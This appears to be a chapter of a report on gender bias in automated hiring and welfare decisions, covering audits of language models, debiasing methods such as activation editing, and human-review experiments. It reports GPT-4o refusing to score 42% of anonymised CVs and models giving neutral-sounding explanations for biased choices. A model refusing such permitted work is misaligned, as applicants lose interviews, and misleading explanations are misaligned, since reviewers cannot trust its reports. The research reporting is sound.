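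Automated debiasing can search subgroups for bias, but people still have to list the characteristics that define a subgroup. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, so a firm with 1,000 applicants would average about one applicant per combination.

Averages can hide gaps between subgroups in real hiring too. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial database and draw up shortlists for employers. In about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, men and women had nearly the same results overall, but for mid-salary jobs women were shortlisted only 79% as often as men. Women aged 46 to 55 also did worse, at 77% of the rate of the best-performing group.

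Non-binary candidates made the shortlist less than a third as often as men, though this rate is based on only 285 non-binary candidates. The data don't include qualifications, and a quarter of the records lack gender, so we can't tell from the audit how much of this gap was due to discrimination. But a debiasing program designed to equalise men and women would have had almost nothing to correct.

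### Hiding gender in word vectors

An early attempt to debias language software shows that a method can pass its own test without removing the problem. Before today's language models, programs often represented each word as a list of a few hundred numbers, called a vector, calculated from the words that appear near it. Words used in similar ways had similar vectors. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that vectors calculated from news articles linked women with homemaking and men with programming.

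They used pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a gender direction g in the vectors, then removed that direction from each word w that should be neutral:

new w = w − (w · g) g

The product w · g measures how far the word leans towards one gender. After the subtraction it is zero, so "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he".

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that most of the gender association remained in the corrected vectors. "Nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and other words that the original vectors had linked with women. They had a program sort the corrected vectors for the 500 words with the strongest female lean and the 500 with the strongest male lean into two clusters, without telling it anything about gender. The clusters matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words. Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the one direction they measured, but a program could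 still recover gender from the other directions.

### When the applicants change

Designers calculate a correction from past data, so it can go out of date. At the Barcelona agency, the gap between the shortlisting rates of men and women shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022 without any debiasing. A correction sized for the 2017 gap would have been far too large by 2022.

Narla suggests monitoring the gap after launch. For each batch of decisions, the monitor takes the number of percentage points by which the gap exceeds 11 and adds it to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total passes 10, so a steady gap of 13 points would set it off at the sixth batch. Narla tested this only on simulated changes, so it is not yet clear how well it would work in practice. A welfare system in Amsterdam is the best-documented case of what can happen when a debiased model is used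 on new people.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help decide which applications for welfare benefits to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people and be right more often. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project using the city's records and interviews.

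The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Applications were labelled by whether they had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. The city had some warning that debiasing might disappoint. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office, CBS, describes a study completed at the city in 2020, which concluded that fairness formulas "don't always deliver on their promises".

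From autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and advocates. In response to their comments, the city used fewer features and dropped age. The council still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, but the city continued it. The council said that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

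Amsterdam also had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares several measures by nationality for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged people, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged people, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
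| Wrongly flagged people, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first two measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of groundless investigations evenly. This is defensible, but people who need no investigation can still face unequal risks of being wrongly flagged. In these figures, 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would flag 28% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed none.

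In May 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that, unlike the model, they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The team then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for the other applications. On the test data, this almost eliminated the difference by nationality. The team did not try to correct the difference by gender, and men remained as likely to be wrongly flagged as before. Full-time parents were already more likely than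 others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew, which the city had not checked for.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not protect migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes. He also questioned whether a government should ever judge people by predictions based on other people's past behaviour.

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, an employee checked each flag before any investigation began, and another made the final decision. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

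| Stage | Gender wrongly flagged more often | Nationality wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
| First model | Men, by 14% | Non-Dutch, by 30% |
| Reweighted model, test data | Men, about as before | Almost no difference |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Women, by 22% | Dutch |

Nobody has established why the pattern reversed. The model also flagged too many people overall, and Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. A higher cut-off could have fixed the over-flagging. But neither the cut-off nor the reweighting, which had left the gender gap unchanged on the test data, obviously explains why women replaced men as the group more often wrongly flagged. The applicants or the way staff judged them may have changed,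 and with so few applications, chance may have played a part. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the 22%.

The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Project staff wanted about another year to improve it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

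Amsterdam went back to using its caseworkers, though the city had found in its own analysis that they were more likely to wrongly flag women. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was also a decision to use a biased process. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory. She wanted the city to deal with low benefits and burdensome paperwork instead. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied.

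## Can language models be trained or told to treat men and women equally?

Developers can make language models react less to an applicant's gender, but telling a model to ignore gender has done little in realistic tests. Hiding names still leaves other clues to gender. The most effective remedy so far changes the model's internal calculations, which most employers cannot access. Audits have also found different results about which gender the models favour, so an employer who corrects a model without testing it first may increase its bias.

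Developers first train language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They then train the models on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of the models' answers, so that the models follow instructions and behave acceptably. They call this second stage post-training, or alignment. An employer can give a finished model a job description and a CV and ask it to score the applicant, without supplying any records of past hires.

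Much of the debiasing software for scoring models therefore can't be used here, because the employer has no training data to reweight and no list of features to edit. Amazon's engineers could make their program ignore the word "women's", whereas a language model reads the whole CV, including the name at the top and the way the applicant describes her work. In Pursuit's *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*, researchers who tested an early version of ChatGPT conclude that it is almost impossible to hide gender in a CV, because gender affects how people talk, what they study and where they work.

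### Audits with opposite results

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 occupations and asked which candidate was better qualified. One CV in each pair had a man's name and the other a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped, so differences between the CVs could not produce an overall preference for one gender. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions. All 22 models favoured women, and women were chosen more often than men in all 70 occupations, though for carpenters the difference was small enough to be chance.

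Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which gender got which label, the models chose men and women equally often. The order of the CVs mattered more than gender, since the models picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time.

The preference for women almost disappeared when the models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10. One likely reason is that scores allow ties. A model can give two equally good CVs an eight, but if it has to choose between them, something as slight as a name may determine its choice. A model that showed no bias when scoring finalists may therefore show one when an employer asks it to pick between them.

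Several other audits found that models favour women. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues), five models scored about 361,000 CVs and gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills. *Auditing large language models* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues) found a slight preference for women. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a bias against men, using real CVs with personal details removed. Seven of the ten models it tested marked men down in at least one of three industries: healthcare, finance and construction.

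Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, ran a broader study than any of these, testing 29 models on 177 occupations that account for nearly half of American employment. They generated candidate profiles from public labour statistics, explicitly stated each candidate's gender and asked the models for a hiring decision. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than men with identical profiles, an advantage equivalent to about one extra year of education. In experiments where researchers sent matched applications to human employers, women's advantage was only 4%.

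The pattern also appears outside English. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 CVs into the standard Japanese format, paired each with 12 male and 12 female names, and had five models score them for jobs at invented Japanese companies. CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. They also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, although women hold only about 11% of managerial posts in Japan.

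Other researchers found the opposite. In an experiment with 332,044 job postings, most of the openly available models favoured men over equally qualified women. In *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, an audit with more than 14,000 invented Mexican CVs, a language model scored women's CVs higher for traditionally masculine jobs when the name and stated gender were changed to a man's. In *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, an early presentation of research at Bocconi University in Milan, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported that models discriminated against women, most of all in male-dominated occupations.

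### A near-zero average with gaps on both sides

The final version of the Bocconi research, *Automating inequality?*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 16 November 2026. As Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) explains, the team studied both the writing and the screening of CVs, because many applicants now use a language model to write the CV that another model will judge. Six models generated 35,280 CVs for 98 American occupations, or 60 per model for each occupation. The team randomly varied the job seeker's gender in the instructions. The models then rated the candidates and suggested salaries.

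The differences began when the models wrote the CVs. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports that CVs generated for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. After the team removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the intended gender of 81% of the CVs. The clues that Parasurama and Sedoc found in real CVs may reflect applicants' own careers and writing habits, but these CVs had no real applicants, so the differences came from the models' associations with the words "man" and "woman".

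Another team found a related pattern when it had ChatGPT generate and rate nearly 40,000 CVs. According to Walsh, ChatGPT portrayed women as younger and less experienced, and rated older men as better qualified.

In the Bocconi experiment, women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold at most 10% of the jobs. In occupations where women hold more than 80%, they scored higher than men by about the same amount. Over all 98 occupations, the two gaps nearly cancelled out.

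An analyst can find out where such a gap comes from by showing the model each CV with either gender attached. If S(text, label) is the score for a given text and stated gender, then:

S(man's text, "man") − S(woman's text, "woman") = wording effect + label effect

wording effect = S(man's text, "man") − S(woman's text, "man")

label effect = S(woman's text, "man") − S(woman's text, "woman")

Suppose the three scores are 80, 79 and 77. The man leads by three points, one from the wording and two from the label. The Bocconi team found both effects, so a woman could lose a little when a model wrote her CV and a little more when a model judged it.

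Small differences in score can matter a good deal near a cut-off. In a simulated first screening, the pass rate for women in the most male occupations was 4.8 percentage points lower than for men. The models also recommended lower pay for women when they knew the candidate's gender. The average difference was 1.6%, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000, and it reached about $186 in occupations with especially unequal pay. Antipov points out that a woman who thinks the figure is objective may ask for less at interview, without knowing that the models would have recommended more for a man. *AI negotiation advice steers women toward caregiving benefits* (Wilson, 2026) similarly reports that models set lower targets for women in a study of salary negotiation.

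These were controlled experiments in English, with invented applicants, so they cannot show how many real women have lost interviews or pay.

### How far this explains the disagreement

In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School and did not work on the study, says the cancelling gaps explain why earlier audits contradicted each other. Testing mostly engineers would show a bias against women, testing mostly nurses would show a bias against men, and averaging all the results would show no bias.

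That explains some of the results. The table shows the models' task in each audit and what happened in male-dominated jobs.

| Audit | What the models did | Overall result | Result in mostly male or senior jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado | Chose one of two CVs | Women chosen 57% of the time | Women still ahead, but by less |
| Bocconi team | Scored CVs that models had written | Almost equal | Women 2.7% lower |
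| *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation* | Scored invented Mexican CVs | Depended on the occupation | Women lower |
| Wang, Shen and Thaler | Decided whom to hire from a profile | Women selected 13% more often | Women further ahead in better-paid jobs |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Scored CVs in Japanese | Women 0.16 points higher out of ten | Women ahead as doctors and finance managers |

In the first three, women do relatively worse where they are rare. In Rozado's data, the larger women's share of an occupation, the more often the models chose the woman (a correlation of 0.48). But gaps that cancel out cannot explain why the models chose women more often in every occupation Rozado tested, or why the models in the Japanese results favoured women about as strongly for doctor and finance manager as for nurse.

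The type of task probably explains part of what is left. Rozado's separate scores were nearly equal, like the Bocconi average, and only the forced choice produced a large gap. How the model learns the candidate's gender also matters. When the Bocconi team used names instead of stating the gender, five of the six models still recommended less pay for women in occupations with a wide pay gap, but GPT 5.4 recommended more. Researchers would have to run the different tasks on the same models and CVs to separate these causes.

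Whichever explanation is right, an employer that checks only the average can miss gaps in particular jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem for race in about four million real applications assessed by one company's screening software, which was not a language model. Earlier studies had pooled all of a company's data and found little disadvantage. The paper examined each position separately and found that about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with a gap large enough to count as adverse impact under American guidelines.

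For each occupation tested, an employer needs roughly 1,700 unrelated CVs from each gender to have a good chance of detecting a 4.8-point gap, if about half of the candidates pass. Showing the model the same CV under two names usually takes far fewer CVs because only the name changes, but it measures only the label effect.

### Telling the model to be neutral

The easiest remedy is an instruction such as "ignore the candidate's gender". It is meant to achieve formal equality, which means that a man and a woman with the same CV should get the same score. It isn't meant to equalize selection rates, and the model still scores the CV as written.

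In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed that models showed little bias in simple tests when given instructions like this. They then kept the instructions but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a rule that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. They tried four versions of the instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. Gaps in interview rates by race or gender now reached 12%. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones.

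Asking the models to explain their decisions didn't help, because the explanations for biased decisions sounded neutral. A manager who read the explanation for one rejected man would have found no mention of gender.

Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models more explicitly, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The women's lead fell from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change small enough to be due to chance. They tried only one wording, and another might work better, but the Bocconi team also found that asking for neutrality changed almost nothing.

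The Bocconi team then told the models to give preference to women, and women's scores rose by more than 20% regardless of occupation. For an employer trying to close the 2.7% gap in the most male-dominated occupations, that correction would have been over seven times too large. In nursing, it would have added to women's existing lead.

This instruction is meant instead to compensate women for a disadvantage, but it doesn't specify how large the disadvantage is or in which jobs it occurs. An employer who wants to make that correction, and may lawfully do so, would do better to measure the gap for each occupation and then adjust the scores by a stated amount, which others can check and dispute.

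### Removing names

Removing candidates' names from CVs prevents a model from using them. When Hoffstedde and colleagues used a program to replace every candidate's name with a neutral marker, the difference between men and women disappeared.

Removing the names had to close the gap, because the two versions of each CV were otherwise identical and any remaining difference was noise. The experiment shows that the names caused the gap, but it doesn't show that removing names would equalise the treatment of real men and women, whose CVs differ in other ways. Taking out the name and every other statement of gender removes the label effect but leaves the wording effect.

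Other clues can bring the bias back. Karvonen and Marks showed this for race by adding one line about membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs. The models' decisions shifted depending on whether the college's students were mostly Black or mostly white. A women's college could reveal an applicant's gender in the same way. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite another recent study in which hobbies and languages were enough to produce bias after the researchers had deleted the names.

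GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the CVs with the neutral marker, apparently because the marker triggered its safety filter. If an employer's software treated a refusal as a rejection, applicants would lose interviews because of a privacy measure. Using ordinary labels such as "Candidate A" might avoid this, but Rozado found that 12 of the 22 models chose "Candidate A" significantly more often than "Candidate B", so the labels should be assigned at random.

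Removing names is still worth doing because it takes little effort and hides the clue that mattered most in these experiments. It has the same aim and the same limits as a gender-blind scoring model. In a report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado recommends hiding demographic details and continuing to monitor the results for each group.

Wording is harder to deal with because some of it describes real experience, as in the recommendation letters for trainee anaesthetists. Applicants can reduce the problem by giving the model detailed facts about their education and experience when it writes their CVs. When the Bocconi team supplied such facts, the CVs generated for men and women became more alike, but the models still judged them differently.

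Style can affect what a model writes as well as how it scores. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) describes research at Johns Hopkins University in which chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to wording associated with women. If someone uses such a reply in a cover letter, the employer's model may then be reading text that already reflects this difference, and removing names would not prevent this.

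### Training the model

Developers could also deal with bias during training. One way is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A developer can show the model two copies of each CV that differ only in gender, and penalise any difference in the scores:

total = error + λ × |score as a man − score as a woman|

This resembles the penalty used on scoring models, where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for equality. But the gap here is between two versions of the same person rather than between all men and all women. The model could reach a gap of zero and still select far more men if the men's CVs were stronger. To get equal selection rates, a developer would have to penalise the difference between the groups' averages instead.

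Peña, Fierrez and colleagues propose another approach for recruitment models. They reduce the gender information available while the model learns, so the target is a form of blinding. With either approach, the developer needs trustworthy examples of good and bad candidates. If an employer fine-tunes a language model on its own past decisions, it brings back the problem of biased labels, which it had avoided by using a ready-made model.

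The post-training that companies already do has been studied more, and the evidence suggests that training meant to make models considerate can itself lead them to treat men and women differently. Gaebler and colleagues suspected that post-training explained the models' slight preference for women. Wang, Shen and Thaler tested this by comparing ten models with their versions from before post-training. Women's advantage grew from roughly 3% before post-training to 13% after it.

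But the earlier versions were not fair judges, because they barely responded to qualifications. Post-training also made the weight on every qualification three to five times as large, and the weight on gender grew only somewhat more. An employer could not solve the problem by going back to an earlier version, because it would choose almost at random.

The benefits were uneven too. Post-training more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. It also made the models penalize women more than men when a profile listed no work experience, even though they rewarded women more than men for the experience they had. A woman applying for her first job might therefore gain much less from the models' general preference for women than a woman with a long career.

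To look for a cause, Wang, Shen and Thaler examined about 110,000 safety examples used to train Olmo 3, the only family of models in their study with fully public training data. Of these examples, 5.8% mentioned gender and 4.6% mentioned disability. Material supporting a group's equal standing was 34% rarer for disability than for gender. This fits the idea that models learn to show more concern for the groups their training examples mention most, but it is a correlation in one family of models. Developers could test the idea by changing the mix of examples and retraining the model.

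Raluca Fulgu and Valerio Capraro described such asymmetries outside hiring in *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (2024). They showed OpenAI's models sentences supposedly written by schoolchildren and asked who the writer might be. The models attributed stereotypically masculine sentences, such as ones about football, to girls more often than they attributed stereotypically feminine ones to boys. In moral dilemmas, GPT-4 rated abusing a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse as more acceptable than abusing a woman. This difference disappeared when they asked the model directly to rank moral violations.

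Fulgu and Capraro suggest that efforts at inclusiveness had mostly encouraged the idea of girls in boys' roles, and much less the reverse. Their explanation is plausible, though they had no access to the training data and those models are now old. It suggests that developers have to decide whether training examples should counter stereotypes about women or teach a model to give the same answer whatever the gender. A model trained only to counter stereotypes about women may still answer differently for men and women.

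### Editing the model's internal calculations

Karvonen and Marks got the best results by changing the model while it runs. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates in a series of layers. Some combinations of these numbers differ systematically between texts about men and texts about women. The method finds that difference and removes it, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to do with word vectors.

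First, Karvonen and Marks ran short invented scenarios about men and about women through the model and averaged the activations for each gender at every layer. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction that represents gender. They scaled each number by how much it normally varies, so that a few volatile ones would not dominate, and then set the length of the direction to one. Call the result u. Next they found how far the average text about men and the average text about women lie along u, and took the midpoint, b. When the model reads a real CV, the program changes each list of activations v as follows:

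new v = v − (v · u − b) u

If texts about men average 2 along this direction and texts about women average 6, the program moves every text to 4 and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Bolukbasi and colleagues had moved only the words that should be neutral, and moved them to zero. When Karvonen and Marks moved language models' activations to zero, some models were so badly damaged that they no longer gave valid answers, and moving the activations to the midpoint did less damage.

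In the realistic tests where the instructions had failed, the gaps typically fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%. The directions came from the short scenarios but also worked on real CVs, which suggests that they represent gender and race fairly generally. Using the race direction also removed most of the effect of the college names, which a name filter would have missed. The models lost little general ability. On a broad test of knowledge, two scored less than 0.5% lower, while versions of a third, Gemma-3, scored 1% to 3.7% lower.

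Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, who removed racial information from two small models. This cut the bias by about half but worked poorly when the wording of the task changed. Gonen and Goldberg could still recover gender from word vectors after the correction, so traces of gender may also survive in other directions in the models Karvonen and Marks tested. But Karvonen and Marks measured the models' decisions, which matter more to an employer than whether some trace remains.

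This method, too, aims for equal treatment of the same CV, whatever it suggests about the applicant's gender. If fewer women than men have the required experience, the edited model will still select fewer women. Only someone who can change the model's calculations can use the method. Most customers of commercial models can only send in text and get text back, so they would need the company that runs the model to make the edit for them.

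### Newer models

More capable models are not reliably fairer. Rozado found that neither larger models nor models that reason at length before answering were less biased. Wang, Shen and Thaler found a preference for women in every post-trained model they tested, from 3 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The Bocconi team tested the most recent models of any of these audits. Antipov lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. In 2024 the same project reported discrimination against women. Two years later the average gap in scores was close to zero, but the gaps within occupations and the lower pay recommendations remained. The models may have improved, or the larger experiment may have measured the gaps better.

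AI companies replace their models every few months, and even within one study, GPT 5.4 differed from the other five models. So employers can't rely on a published audit of an earlier version or a different model. They have to test the version they use, with their own job descriptions and instructions, in each occupation they hire for, and repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

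## Do human reviewers correct a model's unequal treatment?

Human reviewers sometimes correct a model's unequal treatment of men and women, but an organisation can't rely on them to do so. In several experiments, people followed a model's preference for one group even though they were free to ignore it. Recruiters at a Danish job portal, however, contacted women at a rate closer to men's than their software would have.

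Many employers rely on people to review a model's decisions. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review.

### Checking a model and overriding its recommendations

Before a model goes into use, people can test it on past or invented applicants, measure the gap between its results for men and women, and change or reject it. Once it is running, a recruiter or loan officer can override individual recommendations or review a decision when someone appeals.

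Testing a model before launch is much better at finding a pattern than reviewing its decisions one at a time. If a model takes three points off every woman's score, an analyst with a thousand scores can see it, but a recruiter with one woman's file sees only a slightly low score and several plausible reasons for it. But the recruiter may learn something that isn't in the data, for example that an applicant kept her licence up to date during a career break.

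European law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including hiring systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, in which a person has the power to intervene and the review is more than a formality, from "effective" oversight, which prevents harm or makes decisions fairer. A company can arrange meaningful oversight by giving a competent employee the time and authority to override the model. To show that the oversight is also effective, it needs to compare decisions made with and without the review.

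Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, summarise several ways a review can fail. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice blindly, so a reviewer approves biased recommendations along with good ones. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore such advice, which can undo the work of making a model fair. Selective adherence means following the advice when it confirms what the reviewer already believed and overriding it when it doesn't.

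In a hypothetical example, a model recommends 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women. The reviewer accepts 90% of the recommended men but only 70% of the recommended women, so 36 men and 28 women are selected. This selective adherence lowers women's selection rate to 78% of men's, just below the American four-fifths guideline. Testing the model before launch would not have revealed the disparity, because it comes from the reviewer's decisions.

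### 1,411 professionals and two kinds of model

Gaudeul and colleagues, who work with the European Commission's in-house research service (the Joint Research Centre), tested whether reviewers would resist a biased model and accept a fair one. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, which stood for doing a job. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back. The researchers therefore knew how every applicant had performed without needing a manager's opinion.

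They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

To make the fair models, the researchers first tried AI Fairness 360, a toolkit of debiasing methods, but could not get satisfactory results when they protected gender and nationality at the same time. They blinded the models to both instead. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.5% for lending and from 91.3% to 84.5% for hiring. All these figures may be too high, because the researchers had too little data to set some aside for a final test. Even so, a loss of about seven points is far larger than the one percent or less that Höltgen and Oliver found when they left out a protected attribute,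 so a designer can't assume that blinding will have little effect on accuracy.

In the main experiment, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone. The others saw grades from either a fair or a generic model. Each applicant got an overall grade and one for each characteristic the model used, on a scale from two minuses to two pluses. The researchers told these professionals which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. All the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

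Without a model, the reviewers slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. This preference came from the human resources staff, since the bankers showed none. Yet when asked beforehand which type of applicant they favoured, human resources staff had tended to say men. An employer checking whether its recruiters treat men and women differently should therefore look at their choices rather than only ask them.

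The fair model removed the women's lead. The generic model turned it into a disadvantage, according to the conference paper. The detailed results in the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), are less clear-cut. The reversal appears among male professionals and is weaker among female professionals, and the grades for gender had only a marginal influence on choices. The generic model had a clearer effect on choices by nationality, making professionals less likely to choose Italians.

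The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This weak influence could still change the result for women because they started only four points above an even split.

Ignoring the advice cost the professionals money. In the hiring task, those without a model chose people who had completed 59 sums on average, no better than picking at random. The generic model's recommended applicants averaged 65 and the fair model's 61, but the professionals who had these recommendations still chose people who averaged 60. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The professionals with the generic model overrode it often enough to lose most of its accuracy, but their changes did not remove its bias.

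Reviewers' own preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they used a fair model, a generic model or no model. This eases one worry, that a prejudiced reviewer might use a fair model's unbiased ranking as a baseline and then discriminate more precisely. But the fair model didn't remove those preferences. German professionals, for instance, still favoured Germans when they used it.

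The participants also had little idea how the model affected their decisions. Despite the warning, those with the generic model rated it just as fair as the others rated the fair model. How much people said they had relied on the advice was unrelated to how often they followed it. So when reviewers say in a survey that they think critically about the model's output, that is poor evidence that they do.

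### Choices that copied the model

In a University of Washington experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely. Wilson and colleagues tested racial bias, not gender bias, and gave every candidate a man's name. They chose race because earlier tests of language models had found larger gaps by race than by gender. Their results show how readily people adopt a model's bias, but reviewers might react differently to a bias against women.

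The 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, completed 1,526 scenarios. In each, they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Other people had rated these four candidates' work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. A simulated model made the recommendations, so the researchers could set how biased they were.

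Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants showed no significant preference for either group. When the model recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs such as construction manager, participants favoured white candidates 90% of the time. When it recommended only candidates from the other group, participants favoured that group 91% of the time. When the model's bias was more moderate, close to what the researchers had measured in real language models, participants' choices matched it almost exactly. For well-paid jobs, the model recommended white candidates 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time.

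"Favoured" has a narrow meaning here. Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other, and Wilson and colleagues counted which group supplied two. At 90%, each white candidate would get an interview about 95% of the time and each of the others about 55% of the time:

white candidates: 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%

other candidates: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55%

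That is still a large gap between people with equally good CVs, but it doesn't mean participants rejected nine in ten of the candidates the model had passed over.

Doubting the model only partly protected participants from its bias. Some participants said that the recommendations had not been important to them. When the model followed the familiar stereotype, favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs and non-white candidates for badly paid ones, these participants' choices shifted by only 4% on average. When the model was just as biased in the opposite direction, their choices shifted by 49%. They may have recognised the first pattern as prejudice but failed to notice the second.

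### The same screen, two different effects on gender

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment on gender with data from 2019, reported in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*. They showed online workers eight short biographies and asked them to pick the four people with a given occupation, such as surgeon. The other four had an occupation that is easy to confuse with it, such as physician. Each group of four had two women and two men. The biographies had no names, but words such as "she" revealed the person's gender.

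Some workers had no help. Others saw recommendations from a neural network, from a simpler model based only on which words occurred, or from a program that picked at random. The screen looked the same for all of them and didn't show how the recommendations were made. The table shows the share of women in the right occupation who were picked, minus the same share for men.

| Who chose | Surgeons | Paralegals |
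|---|---|---|
| People alone | −6 points | +9 points |
| Neural network alone | −7 | +11 |
| People with the neural network | −3 | +3 |
| Simpler model alone | −16 | +23 |
| People with the simpler model | −16 | +15 |

The workers' gaps shrank enough with the neural network that they could be due to chance, even though the network had gaps of its own. The workers adopted all of the simpler model's bias against female surgeons and most of its bias in favour of female paralegals.

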